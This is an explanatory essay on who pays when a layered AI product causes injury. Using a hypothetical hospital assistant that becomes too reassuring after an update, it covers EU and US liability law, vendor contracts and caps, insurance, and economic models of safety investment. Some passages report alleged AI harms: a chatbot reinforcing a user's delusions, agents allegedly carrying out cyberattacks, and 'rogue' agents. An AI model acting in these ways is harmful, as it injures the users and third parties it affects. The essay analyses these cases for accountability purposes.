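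Manufacturers keep some defenses. Unless a member state has removed this defense, they can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. That argument would rarely excuse a faulty update if a few hundred saved messages could have exposed the fault. Manufacturers may have a better argument about advice. In 2021, the EU's top court ruled under the older directive that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. Under the new directive, too, information is not a product, so the patient would again do better to complain about the assistant's failure to call a nurse.

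National law mostly governs recourse between the firms, with one special rule for small software makers. A company that builds a small firm's software into its own product can't recover from that firm if it agreed by contract to give up the right. Because the rule protects the maker of a component, it could protect a startup that supplies a symptom checker to a large health-records company. It wouldn't help the hospital's vendor, even if the vendor were small, because the component maker in that case is the model's developer.

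Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses:

- death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. A job applicant rejected by a misaligned hiring tool would have to rely on other laws. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, including claims for some of these harms. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after governments and lawmakers failed to agree on it.

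### Two updates, two results

The hospital's assistant could become too reassuring because the developer updated the model or because the vendor told it to avoid alarming language. The table sets out the likely results, which are inferences because these rules are largely untested on layered AI products.

| Law | The developer's update caused the change | The vendor's new instruction caused the change |
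|---|---|---|
| US negligence | Developer liable if it tested or warned carelessly; vendor liable if it should have caught the change | Vendor liable if careless; developer probably not |
| US product liability, if software is a product | Developer liable if the model was itself defective or lacked a proper warning; vendor liable if the finished assistant was defective | Vendor liable if the assistant was defective; developer protected unless it helped to build the assistant |
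| EU directive | Vendor and developer liable for the full loss, unless the developer proves that the vendor's design was to blame | Vendor liable; developer probably not |

Under the EU directive, the patient can sue the vendor whichever update caused the harm. Identifying the right firm in the chain, which is difficult in negligence claims, therefore matters mainly to the firms. If the vendor can't pay, it also matters to the patient, who would then need to show that the model was defective, while the developer would try to blame the vendor's instructions.

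The hospital is normally outside the directive because it only uses the product, so a claim against it would depend on national law. But the hospital could count as a manufacturer if it put its own name on the assistant and presented it as its own product.

### American lawsuits and bills

Most of the suits against AI developers concern chatbots that the developer supplied directly to the public. Ramakrishnan lists one that a teenager's parents filed against OpenAI after his suicide in 2025, and seven more that others filed against the company on one day that November. OpenAI argues in part that the parents' son was already mentally ill, which makes causation a central issue. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions about his mother, whom he then killed. That suit may test what a developer owes to people who never used its model. VandeHei and Allen described the legal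 fights over AI in October 2026 as "in discovery and headed toward juries." These OpenAI suits are unlikely to decide how a developer and an independent vendor should share responsibility.

Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks by the company's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. If a model does harm during testing, there may be no sale to base a product liability claim on, which supports Ramakrishnan's argument for using negligence. The suit is at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven.

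The Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm was more hopeful about tort law, calling it flexible enough for new situations. But he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable and warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026).

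None of the following federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would help the patient most directly. It would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

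The Senate's newer proposals focus on hacking and catastrophic risks. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. This is close to a negligence standard, but it would not help a patient whose assistant missed a blood clot.

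According to The Regulatory Review, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would require consumer-facing agents to have documented, limited and revocable permission from their users and to keep records of their actions. Those records could help a victim show what an agent did, but the bill's main provisions don't determine who pays.

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template for state legislation, goes much further. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published it in July 2026, and it has no force unless a state enacts it. It would classify the most capable general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model, to the extent that each one's conduct was a proximate cause. Courts would consider whether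 the developer retested the model after significant changes when judging whether it was defective. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. The bill would also void contracts that require other firms to reimburse a developer for this liability.

A developer would stop being the manufacturer only if it proved that someone else had substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably foresee, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning and prompt writing would not count as substantial alterations. So if the vendor's line about alarming language caused the patient's injury, the developer would still be the manufacturer. The rule's effect is limited because the patient would have to show that the model was defective and that the developer's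 own conduct contributed to the injury. Even so, a developer would have a strong reason to watch how vendors use its model. This could improve safety, but it could also lead developers to refuse medical customers.

Federal law could still override state rules. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI developers that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. If that included ordinary tort claims, the patient might no longer be able to sue the developer under state law, and a duty that only the government could enforce would not give the patient another way to sue.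 An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers. It would override certain state AI rules but might leave considerable room for state laws that apply to everyone, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

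## Who bears the loss after contracts and insurance?

Suppose the patient with the swollen calf sues only the hospital and wins $2 million. The hospital has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the developer, but the patient signed neither, so neither can reduce what the patient receives. The hospital has to pay and can then try to recover money from the other two firms. How much it recovers depends heavily on the contracts.

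A hospital might try to bind the patient as well by putting a waiver in the portal's terms of use. The Supreme Court of California refused to enforce a similar waiver in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), where a hospital had required a patient to give up the right to sue for negligence before admitting him. The court reasoned that people who need treatment are in no position to bargain over such a term.

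### Recovering the $2 million

If the court again assigns 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to the vendor and 20 percent to the hospital, the hospital can claim contribution of $1 million from the developer and $600,000 from the vendor, and bears the remaining $400,000 itself. But it has to prove that each of them would have been liable to the patient. Neither took part in the trial, so neither has to accept its findings, and the hospital needs evidence about the update, which the patient may not have needed.

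In many states, including California, a firm that settles with the victim in good faith is protected from contribution claims. If the developer had settled with the patient for $300,000, the court would subtract that sum from what the hospital owes, but the hospital couldn't recover the other $700,000 from the developer. A judge can withhold this protection if the payment was far too low.

A firm that was not careless has a stronger claim. Under the American Law Institute's 2000 restatement on dividing liability, a firm that is liable only vicariously, for another firm's fault, can recover from that firm everything it paid, plus reasonable legal costs. A seller that only passed on someone else's defective product can do the same. If the hospital is liable only because it delegated its task to a careless vendor, the vendor should owe it the full $2 million.

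Contracts can reduce these rights to very little. Suppose, as before, that the hospital pays the vendor $200,000 a year. If their contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees, the vendor owes $200,000, even where the general law would have made it pay $600,000 or $2 million. If the contract also excludes consequential loss, meaning indirect loss from a breach, the vendor may argue that it owes nothing. It is debatable whether such a clause covers money paid to an injured outsider, so a careful lawyer writes the answer into the contract.

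The developer's cap doesn't limit the hospital's contribution claim, because the hospital has no contract with the developer. A vendor can prevent that claim by having the hospital agree not to sue the vendor's suppliers. If the vendor has agreed to indemnify the developer, the vendor pays the developer's share. The table assumes that every firm can pay and that courts enforce each term.

| Arrangement | Hospital bears | Vendor bears | Developer bears |
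|---|---|---|---|
| No contract terms on liability | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Vendor's liability to the hospital capped at $200,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Same cap, and the vendor indemnifies the developer | $800,000 | $1,200,000 | $0 |
| Same cap, and the hospital has agreed not to sue the developer | $1,800,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Vendor covers the hospital's whole loss; developer's liability to the vendor capped at $50,000 | $0 | $1,950,000 | $50,000 |

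In states where each firm owes only its own share, a careless hospital would pay $400,000 and have nothing to recover. If it was liable for the vendor's fault rather than its own, it would still need to recover what it paid.

### What developers promise their customers

The leading developers' standard terms contain most of these clauses. Large customers can negotiate better ones, though such deals are seldom public.

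OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement for businesses limits each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence, willful misconduct and indemnities. OpenAI kept the 12-month cap in the version dated January 1, 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, a company that tracks changes in online terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* set the same limit, expressly apply it to negligence and strict product liability, and exempt only indemnities. Google Cloud's cap is also 12 months of fees, according to ConductAtlas.

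OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all offer indemnities for intellectual property claims. Google Cloud describes two, one for its training data and one for the model's output. If the message assistant's reply copied a paragraph from a medical textbook, the developer might defend the vendor against the publisher, subject to various exceptions. But neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard indemnity would cover the vendor if the same reply injured the patient.

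The customer may have to protect the developer against injury claims. OpenAI requires customers to indemnify it, with no cap, for outsiders' claims related to their applications, which would include the message assistant. Anthropic requires less, asking customers to cover only claims related to their inputs or to prohibited uses. But inputs include anything a user submits, so Anthropic could argue that a lawsuit over a reply to a patient's message relates to an input. If a developer's careless update caused the injury, the vendor would have a good defense against either company's demand, because courts in many states, including California, hesitate to read a general indemnity as covering the protected firm's own active negligence unless the wording is clear.

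Medical products face further conditions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers to use the API in clinical practice or to give medical advice, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* indicates that the ban was still in place in 2026. A vendor that built the hospital's assistant on the Gemini API would breach Google's terms from the first day.

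The November 2024 version of OpenAI's separate healthcare addendum looks more generous. It raises the cap to $1 million or three times the customer's yearly payments, whichever is greater. For a vendor paying $50,000 a year, that is 20 times the ordinary limit. But OpenAI disclaims responsibility for any advice or diagnosis a patient receives, so the higher cap probably matters more for leaked records than for missed blood clots. The vendor must test the model's accuracy for its own uses, tell hospitals about the model's limitations, and ensure that only suitably qualified people use the output in healthcare work. A vendor whose assistant answers patients by itself would probably violate that last requirement, and OpenAI could then demand an indemnity.

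### How common are these terms?

Law firms often repeat the figure that 88 percent of AI vendors cap their liability. It comes from Mack's article *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published around March 2025, which uses data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. TermScout's figure for online software generally was 81 percent, so these caps are not specific to AI. Warranties differed more. Only 17 percent of the AI contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42 percent for online software, and 17 percent included a commitment to obey all applicable laws, compared with 36 percent.

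Mack thanks TermScout for data from thousands of technology agreements but does not give the number of AI contracts or explain how TermScout chose them, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. Jones Walker's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) attributes the 88 percent to "a recent study" and adds that the caps often limit damages to monthly subscription fees, a detail absent from Mack's article. Later in the same piece, Jones Walker describes the usual cap as annual fees or a modest multiple of them. The annual figure fits better with older evidence from Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022), which put the normal cap for vendors at 12 months' fees or somewhat more.

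### The vendor in the middle

A hospital may refuse to buy the assistant without a full indemnity, and a small vendor that needs the sale may agree, even though its developer has promised it almost nothing. In the last row of the table, that vendor owes the hospital $2 million, a full year's revenue, and can recover $50,000. If the vendor can raise only $500,000, the hospital is $1.5 million short unless it can prove a contribution claim directly against the developer.

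The developer's protection depends on the same vendor's ability to pay. If the developer pays the hospital $1 million and the vendor that owes it indemnity is bankrupt, the developer bears the $1 million. A vendor's insolvency can therefore leave part of the loss with the developer that made the update, but only if somebody has the evidence to make that developer pay.

Hospitals that negotiate often get a second, higher cap for particular claims. Legal Evolution found one in over 32 percent of negotiated agreements, most often for problems with data. So a hospital could recover up to $5 million if the vendor leaks its records, but only up to $200,000 if the assistant misses an emergency.

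Some vendors pass on less legal protection than they receive. The software company IPsoft tells customers that it has not tested or verified the outputs of its AI features, and it does not cover claims that an output infringes intellectual property. A vendor that built on OpenAI's model and used similar terms could have an indemnity from OpenAI for such claims but give its customers none.

### When the law overrides the contract

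American courts usually enforce caps on liability between businesses, even lopsided ones, but they are less willing to protect serious wrongdoing. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the Supreme Court of California held that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury. California courts also generally refuse to enforce advance releases for gross negligence, but it is less certain how far that rule applies to contracts between companies that only cap damages. A developer that released an update after its own tests showed missed emergencies would be much more exposed to damages above the cap than one that had tested too little.

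English law has a stricter rule, but it protects victims more than it protects companies from each other. Under the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*, a business cannot exclude or limit its liability for negligently causing death or injury. In *Thompson v. T. Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a firm hired out an excavator with a driver, who negligently killed a man at a quarry. The hire contract made the customer responsible for the driver's negligence. The Court of Appeal let the hire firm recover from its customer what it owed the widow, because the clause did not affect her right to compensation. A developer could use the same reasoning to defend an indemnity from a vendor, though other limits in standard terms must still be reasonable. (Anthropic's contracts with British customers are under Irish law, so the act may not apply to them.)

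The EU's revised Product Liability Directive mostly leaves recourse between firms to national law. But if a manufacturer builds a small firm's software into its product and agrees not to seek recourse from that firm, the directive upholds the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both require arbitration, so a vendor's dispute with either over a bad update would normally be private, and other hospitals using the model might never hear of it.

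### What insurance covers

The hospital's liability insurer would normally pay the patient, apart from a deductible, and then take over the hospital's claims against the vendor and the developer. The insurer gets no better rights than the hospital had, so if their contract caps the vendor's liability to the hospital at $200,000, the insurer can collect at most $200,000 from the vendor.

Most insurance policies were not written with AI in mind. Insurers use the term "silent AI" when a policy neither includes nor excludes AI risks, so the insurer may have to pay for losses it did not price in. Douglas writes in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, but does not name the report the figure comes from. Douglas also cites a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers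 had already had losses linked to AI.

An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI can help the hospital. Anat Lior, the legal scholar who argued for treating AI like an employee, told Douglas that existing policies, such as malpractice insurance for doctors who use AI, already cover much of this risk. Lior, who also consults for an insurer, doubts that AI exclusions will spread the way exclusions did in the early days of cyber insurance, because AI has too many uses.

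Some insurers have instead moved to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance, which applies to almost any use of AI. An insurer may leave an optional exclusion out of a particular policy, so the wording alone doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

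The vendor is more likely than the hospital to have a gap in its coverage. Its general liability policy may exclude generative AI or professional services, while its policy for technology errors may exclude bodily injury. Many policies also exclude liability that a company takes on only by contract, so a vendor that signs a generous indemnity to win the hospital's business may have no insurance to cover it. The hospital should ask to see the full policy, since a certificate showing a high coverage limit won't list every exclusion.

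A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay when an AI product performs worse than it did at the start, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent. This comes close to insuring drift, but it fits the hospital case less well, because an assistant could become worse at recognizing emergencies while its overall accuracy hardly changed.

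Such insurers have a reason to test a model before they cover it. AIUC, an American startup that insures AI agents, combines its cover with an audit standard and repeated testing. There is little public evidence that ordinary liability insurers require hospitals or vendors to monitor their AI, since insurers rarely publish the conditions they negotiate. Jones Walker, a law firm, advises companies to document their AI governance to support insurance claims, but this doesn't show that insurers require it.

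### Contract terms that deal with drift

Business Law Today (2024) advises companies that buy AI to get performance and accuracy warranties and an indemnity from the vendor. Jones Walker also recommends audit rights and measurable performance guarantees. Most of these terms help after something has gone wrong. A hospital worried about drift also needs terms that require the vendor to notify it of changes in time to act.

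Developers' standard terms offer customers little protection when a model's behavior changes. OpenAI promises to notify customers of an update that "materially reduces the Services functionality." The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement on 30 days' notice, and may still owe any minimum spending it committed to. An assistant that has become too reassuring still answers every message, so OpenAI might not regard its functionality as reduced. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no promise about changes in a model's behavior. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation, which could help a vendor that pinned a dated model version and received something else. The liability cap would still apply to that claim.

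Developers give more notice when they retire a model entirely. OpenAI sets a minimum of six months for generally available models, three months for specialized variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. But it gave only three months' notice in October 2026 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic promises at least 60 days in *Model deprecations*. Google Cloud gives 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service, as ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* also records, but a service can outlast many versions of a model.

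A vendor that reaches the model through another company's platform may get less notice before the model is withdrawn. DigitalOcean, which resells access to several developers' models, normally gives 14 days' notice, though it may adjust this to the developer's schedule. The data company Snowflake planned to drop Claude Opus 4 on May 1, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, but Anthropic kept the model until June 15. A vendor that promises the hospital 90 days to test a replacement may not get enough notice to keep that promise.

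Fine-tuning makes model retirement even harder to handle. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with the model they came from, and from January 6, 2027 it will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs even from existing customers. A vendor that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on hospital messages can't do the same with the model's successor, so it will have to get the same behavior another way, perhaps through instructions. The hospital should treat the result as a new product.

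The hospital's contract should therefore require the vendor to pin a dated version of the model wherever it can, and to give notice of the developer's changes and of its own changes to prompts, tools and filters. It could also require the vendor to test each change on the 500 saved messages before making it, and to share the results. If the new version answers messages that the old one passed to a nurse, the vendor would have to hold it back until the hospital agrees. These terms are more useful than a general promise of accuracy because both sides can check whether the vendor kept them.

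Contracts need a separate term on logs. OpenAI's addendum requires health data sent through its API to go through a service that does not retain the content. This protects privacy, but the developer may then have no record of the reply that injured the patient. The vendor or the hospital has to keep one, along with the model version and the instructions in force at the time. The addendum also requires OpenAI to report privacy breaches and security incidents promptly, but it does not require a similar report when a model starts giving worse medical answers. A hospital could ask its vendor to warn it when other hospitals report the same error, with patients' details removed.

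A right to return to the old version is useful only while that version is available. Some developers will keep an old version available for a fee. OpenAI, for example, tells customers that they may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. A small vendor is unlikely to be able to afford this for one hospital. The hospital can still keep enough nurses available to answer the messages if it has to switch the assistant off.

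## What do economic models of the AI supply chain predict?

Contracts and insurance settle which firm pays for an injury, but each firm decides how careful to be based partly on what it expects the others to do. In an essay for Fast Company Middle East, Benjamin Laufer of Cornell Tech compares AI to restaurant food. If food rules applied only to restaurants, their suppliers might check less carefully, knowing restaurants would have to inspect the ingredients anyway.

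Researchers can examine this worry with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, concluded that a weak safety standard for the firms that build on a model can make the finished product less safe. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzed a similar chain and found no such effect. Both papers mainly study safety standards set in advance, not lawsuits. Their models also have only two layers, so the hospital and its vendor would count as one firm.

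### How a weak standard can backfire

In the simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' model, safety is a single number. The developer (their "generalist") moves first and brings the model up to some level of safety. The vendor (their "specialist") adds to that and sells the product. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so every further step costs more than the one before. With both cost parameters and the revenue per unit of safety set to 1, and an even split, each firm earns:

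profit = ½ × total safety − (own contribution)²

Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25 units of safety. An extra unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, but the firm that pays for it keeps half. At a contribution of *x*, the extra unit costs 2*x*, so the firm raises its contribution until 2*x* = ½. Total safety is 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and earns a profit of 0.1875.

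Now suppose a regulator forbids the vendor to sell anything with a safety level below 0.49. The product already passes, but the rule lets the developer profit by contributing nothing. Before the rule, contributing nothing would have lowered the developer's profit, because the vendor would still have added only 0.25 and the developer's half of the revenue would have been 0.125. Under the rule, the vendor must bring the product up to 0.49 by itself or leave the market. It receives 0.245, spends 0.2401 and earns about 0.005, just enough to keep it in the market. The developer earns 0.245 for doing nothing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

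That drop is tiny, but a slightly weaker standard causes a larger one. The developer gains by contributing nothing whenever half the required safety level exceeds the 0.1875 it earned before, which happens when the standard is above 0.375. Lower standards change nothing, but a standard of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.38.

Standards above 0.5 can't backfire, since they require more safety than the market was providing, but they can take away the vendor's profit. If a standard of 1 applied only to the vendor, the developer would contribute about 0.29, just enough to keep the vendor from quitting. The developer would earn about 0.41 and the vendor nothing.

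Laufer and colleagues proved that in every game of this simple kind, some weak standard backfires, provided that both firms get a share of the revenue. The full model also lets the firms invest in performance. In a revised edition of the paper, they proved that some weak standard backfires in this model too whenever the firms would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation.

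Backfiring can also occur without an even split. In one variation, after the regulator announces the 0.49 standard, the firms choose a new split that maximizes their combined profit. The developer then takes about 88 percent of the revenue and does half the safety work, contributing 0.245. Safety is still only 0.49, and the vendor makes no profit. A vendor seems unlikely to accept that split, but Laufer and colleagues also found backfiring in simulations with other bargaining rules, including one that favors whichever firm is worse off.

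### Standards for both firms

The results are much better if the developer must reach a safety level of at least 0.5 and the finished product at least 1. Each firm then contributes 0.5 at a cost of 0.25. They split revenue of 1 equally, so each earns a profit of 0.25. Safety doubles, and both firms are better off than they were without any rule.

The firms did not each contribute 0.5 voluntarily because the vendor moves last. If the developer contributed 0.5 in return for a promise that the vendor would do the same, the vendor would earn more by breaking the promise and contributing only 0.25. The vendor would then earn 0.3125 and the developer 0.125, which is less than the developer earns by contributing 0.25. The developer can foresee this, so it contributes only 0.25. Regulation solves the problem by making the vendor's promise credible. An enforceable contract that specified both contributions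 could do the same, which is an argument for terms that require particular tests instead of promising safety in general.

The two standards also have to be reasonably balanced. If the standard were only 0.1 for the developer and 0.49 for the product, the developer would contribute exactly 0.1 and safety would still fall to 0.49. In this model, a standard that applies to the developer alone never lowers safety.

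Laufer argues in the Fast Company Middle East essay that policy debates about which single actor is best placed to prevent harm "miss the point," and that lawmakers should ask what they need each firm to contribute and how a rule for one firm will change what the others do. This is a fair criticism of legal tests that look for the firm best placed to prevent an injury, at least where two firms' efforts can replace each other. The criticism is weaker when only one firm can correct the fault, as when a developer's update has changed a model that the vendor cannot retrain.

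### A model with competitors and accidents

Tsoy's model has one developer, which Tsoy calls the provider, and several competing firms that adapt its model and use it in their own businesses. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking. The firms bear all the costs of such accidents, including penalties and damage to their reputations, and the developer bears none. The game has four steps:

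1. The developer enters the market and chooses how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

Tsoy measures investment as the number of examples used in safety training. Each firm adds:

k\* = max(0, kₘ − n^ρ)

- **k\*** is the number of examples the firm adds itself.
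- **n** is the developer's investment, counted so that *n* = 1 means no extra safety training.
- **ρ** (rho), between 0 and 1, describes how well the developer's examples carry over to the firm's own task. The developer's *n* examples are worth n^ρ of the firm's own.
- **kₘ** is the total safety training the firm wants, the point at which one more example would cost as much as it saves.

That target is kₘ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce, β is how quickly that cost falls as training increases, *A* is how much the firm's profit falls when its costs rise, and λ is what the firm pays for each example.

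Suppose kₘ is 100 and ρ is ½. If the developer invests 100 examples, they are worth 10 of the firm's own, and the firm adds 90. If the developer invests 400, they are worth 20, and the firm adds 80. The total is 100 either way. It would rise above 100 only if the developer invested more than 10,000 examples, in which case the firm would add none.

### Who invests too much, and who too little?

Competition tends to make the firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win customers from its rivals, so much of its gain comes at their expense. Suppose there are ten firms, β is 1, and their products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each firm would aim for twice the safety level that maximizes their combined profit.

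"Too much" here means too much from the industry's point of view. Tsoy finds that the firms' investment can also be too high by a measure of welfare that includes the value customers get from the products. But this measure doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to customers, so the finding is no reason for an injured patient to want less safety.

The developer may invest too little in safety training. The training helps every firm that uses the model, but the developer has already spent the money when it bargains over fees, and it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the ten firms pay $4 for each training example and the developer pays $1. Both sides have equal bargaining power, the fee is a flat subscription, and, as before, kₘ is 100 and ρ is ½. The developer would invest in 100 examples, although 400 would be best for the industry given how the firms respond. Each firm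 therefore adds 90 examples instead of 80. Together the firms spend an extra $400, while the developer saves only $300.

Total safety is 100 in both cases, so the developer's low investment wastes $100 but makes no one less safe. Low investment can reduce safety only where the developer does so much safety work that the firms add none, which is more likely when the developer has many customers.

The firms would be willing to pay the developer an extra $300 to save themselves $400, but this doesn't happen because each firm bargains separately. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidize the developer's safety work and tax the industry to help pay for it. If the developer instead charged for each use, as developers often do for API access, the firms would use the model less, and the developer would invest in only about 66 examples rather than 100.

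### Why the two models disagree

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never reduces total safety investment, whether it applies to the total or only to the developer. Suppose a regulator requires a total of 90 when the firms already reach 100. If the developer invested less, the firms would bring the total back to 100, as they would without the rule. If the regulator required 120, the firms would add more training and the developer would invest at least as much as before. Very strict standards can still make AI unprofitable, and then the firms may stop using it or the developer may leave the market.

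The models differ most in how the vendor or firm responds when the developer does less on safety. Laufer and colleagues' vendor adds 0.25 to safety whatever it receives, so an unregulated developer that does less ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. The standard forces the vendor to make up the shortfall, which gives the developer a new reason to do less. Tsoy's firms make up the shortfall even without a standard, because accidents cost them most when safety is low. A weak standard therefore gives the developer no new opportunity to do less.

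The developer's incentive to invest also depends on when payment is agreed. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the revenue split is fixed before the developer invests, so it keeps its share even if it does nothing. In Tsoy's model, the developer bargains after investing, so a less safe AI model earns it a lower fee.

| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Why safety pays | Customers pay more for a safer product | Accidents cost the firms money |
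| When the developer's payment is set | Before it invests | After it invests |
| Response when the developer does less, with no standard | The vendor adds the same amount as before | The firms make up the difference |
| Effect of a weak standard for the vendor or firms | Can reduce safety | None |

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not directly modeling competition or bargaining. The costs and the timing of the bargaining seem to matter more than competition. Each firm in Tsoy's model chooses its safety training without regard to how much its rivals do, so a lone firm would also fill the gap. Backfiring still occurred when Laufer and colleagues added bargaining, but their firms bargained before investing.

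The hospital's chain has features of both models. A small vendor usually pays the developer's published price, which doesn't fall when an update is poorly tested. In that respect, the developer is more like the one in Laufer and colleagues' model. But the vendor may lose customers or face lawsuits if its assistant misses emergencies, so it has a reason to fill gaps, as Tsoy's firms do.

But a vendor can fill only the safety gaps it knows about. In both models, the vendor or firm knows how safe the developer's model is before deciding what to add, and the developer invests only once, at the start. An update that arrives after the vendor has finished testing reverses that order. A vendor that doesn't notice the change will neither compensate for it nor bargain for a lower fee.

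### Making the developer liable

In an appendix, Tsoy considers what would happen if the developer became liable for accidents, assuming that it charges for each use. The developer and each firm then bargain over the firm's safety training as well as the fee, because the developer wants to ensure that the firm does enough.

If a regulator simply moves part of the firms' liability to the developer, safety investment and profits don't change, because the developer passes the cost on through higher fees. For example, if a firm expects accidents to cost it $100,000 a year and half of that liability moves to the developer, the firm might pay $50,000 more in fees.

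But this prediction depends on whether the two firms can bargain over both price and safety training, and whether both can pay for the accidents assigned to them. A small vendor that accepts a large developer's standard terms doesn't bargain over either, and it may be unable to pay for a serious accident. Moving the vendor's liability to the developer could then make a real difference.

Adding new liability, rather than shifting existing liability, has two opposing effects on the incentive to invest in safety training. Firms have more reason to invest in it if they must pay for accidents it could prevent. But they must also pay for accidents that would happen even with perfect training, which makes the product less profitable, so they produce less of it and gain less from making it safer.

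In Tsoy's formulas, the incentive depends on the preventable accident cost multiplied by a margin, the gap between the most customers would pay and the cost of serving them. If new liability doubled the preventable cost and reduced the margin by 10 percent, the incentive would grow by 80 percent (2 × 0.9 = 1.8). If it doubled the preventable cost but reduced the margin by 60 percent, the incentive would shrink by 20 percent (2 × 0.4 = 0.8).

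Insurance can also weaken the incentive to invest in safety. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which examines how to insure AI agents, concludes that a provider with full insurance and no liability of its own would spend as little as possible on safety. In Tsoy's main model, the developer invests in safety without being liable, but only because its customers pay for accidents and will therefore pay more for a safer AI model. If an insurer covered those customers completely for a flat premium, they would have little reason to pay more. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* recommends keeping the provider partly liable and tying coverage to monitoring and disclosure.

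### From safety standards to liability

The effect that Laufer and colleagues describe could also occur under liability law. Suppose patients can sue only hospitals and vendors, and contracts protect the developer from having to reimburse them. The developer may then leave more of the safety work to the hospitals and vendors. The comparison is closest under negligence, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, much as a firm that meets a safety standard avoids the penalty. Strict liability works more like the accident costs in Tsoy's model, which firms pay however careful they have been and which Tsoy likens to liability imposed after an accident.

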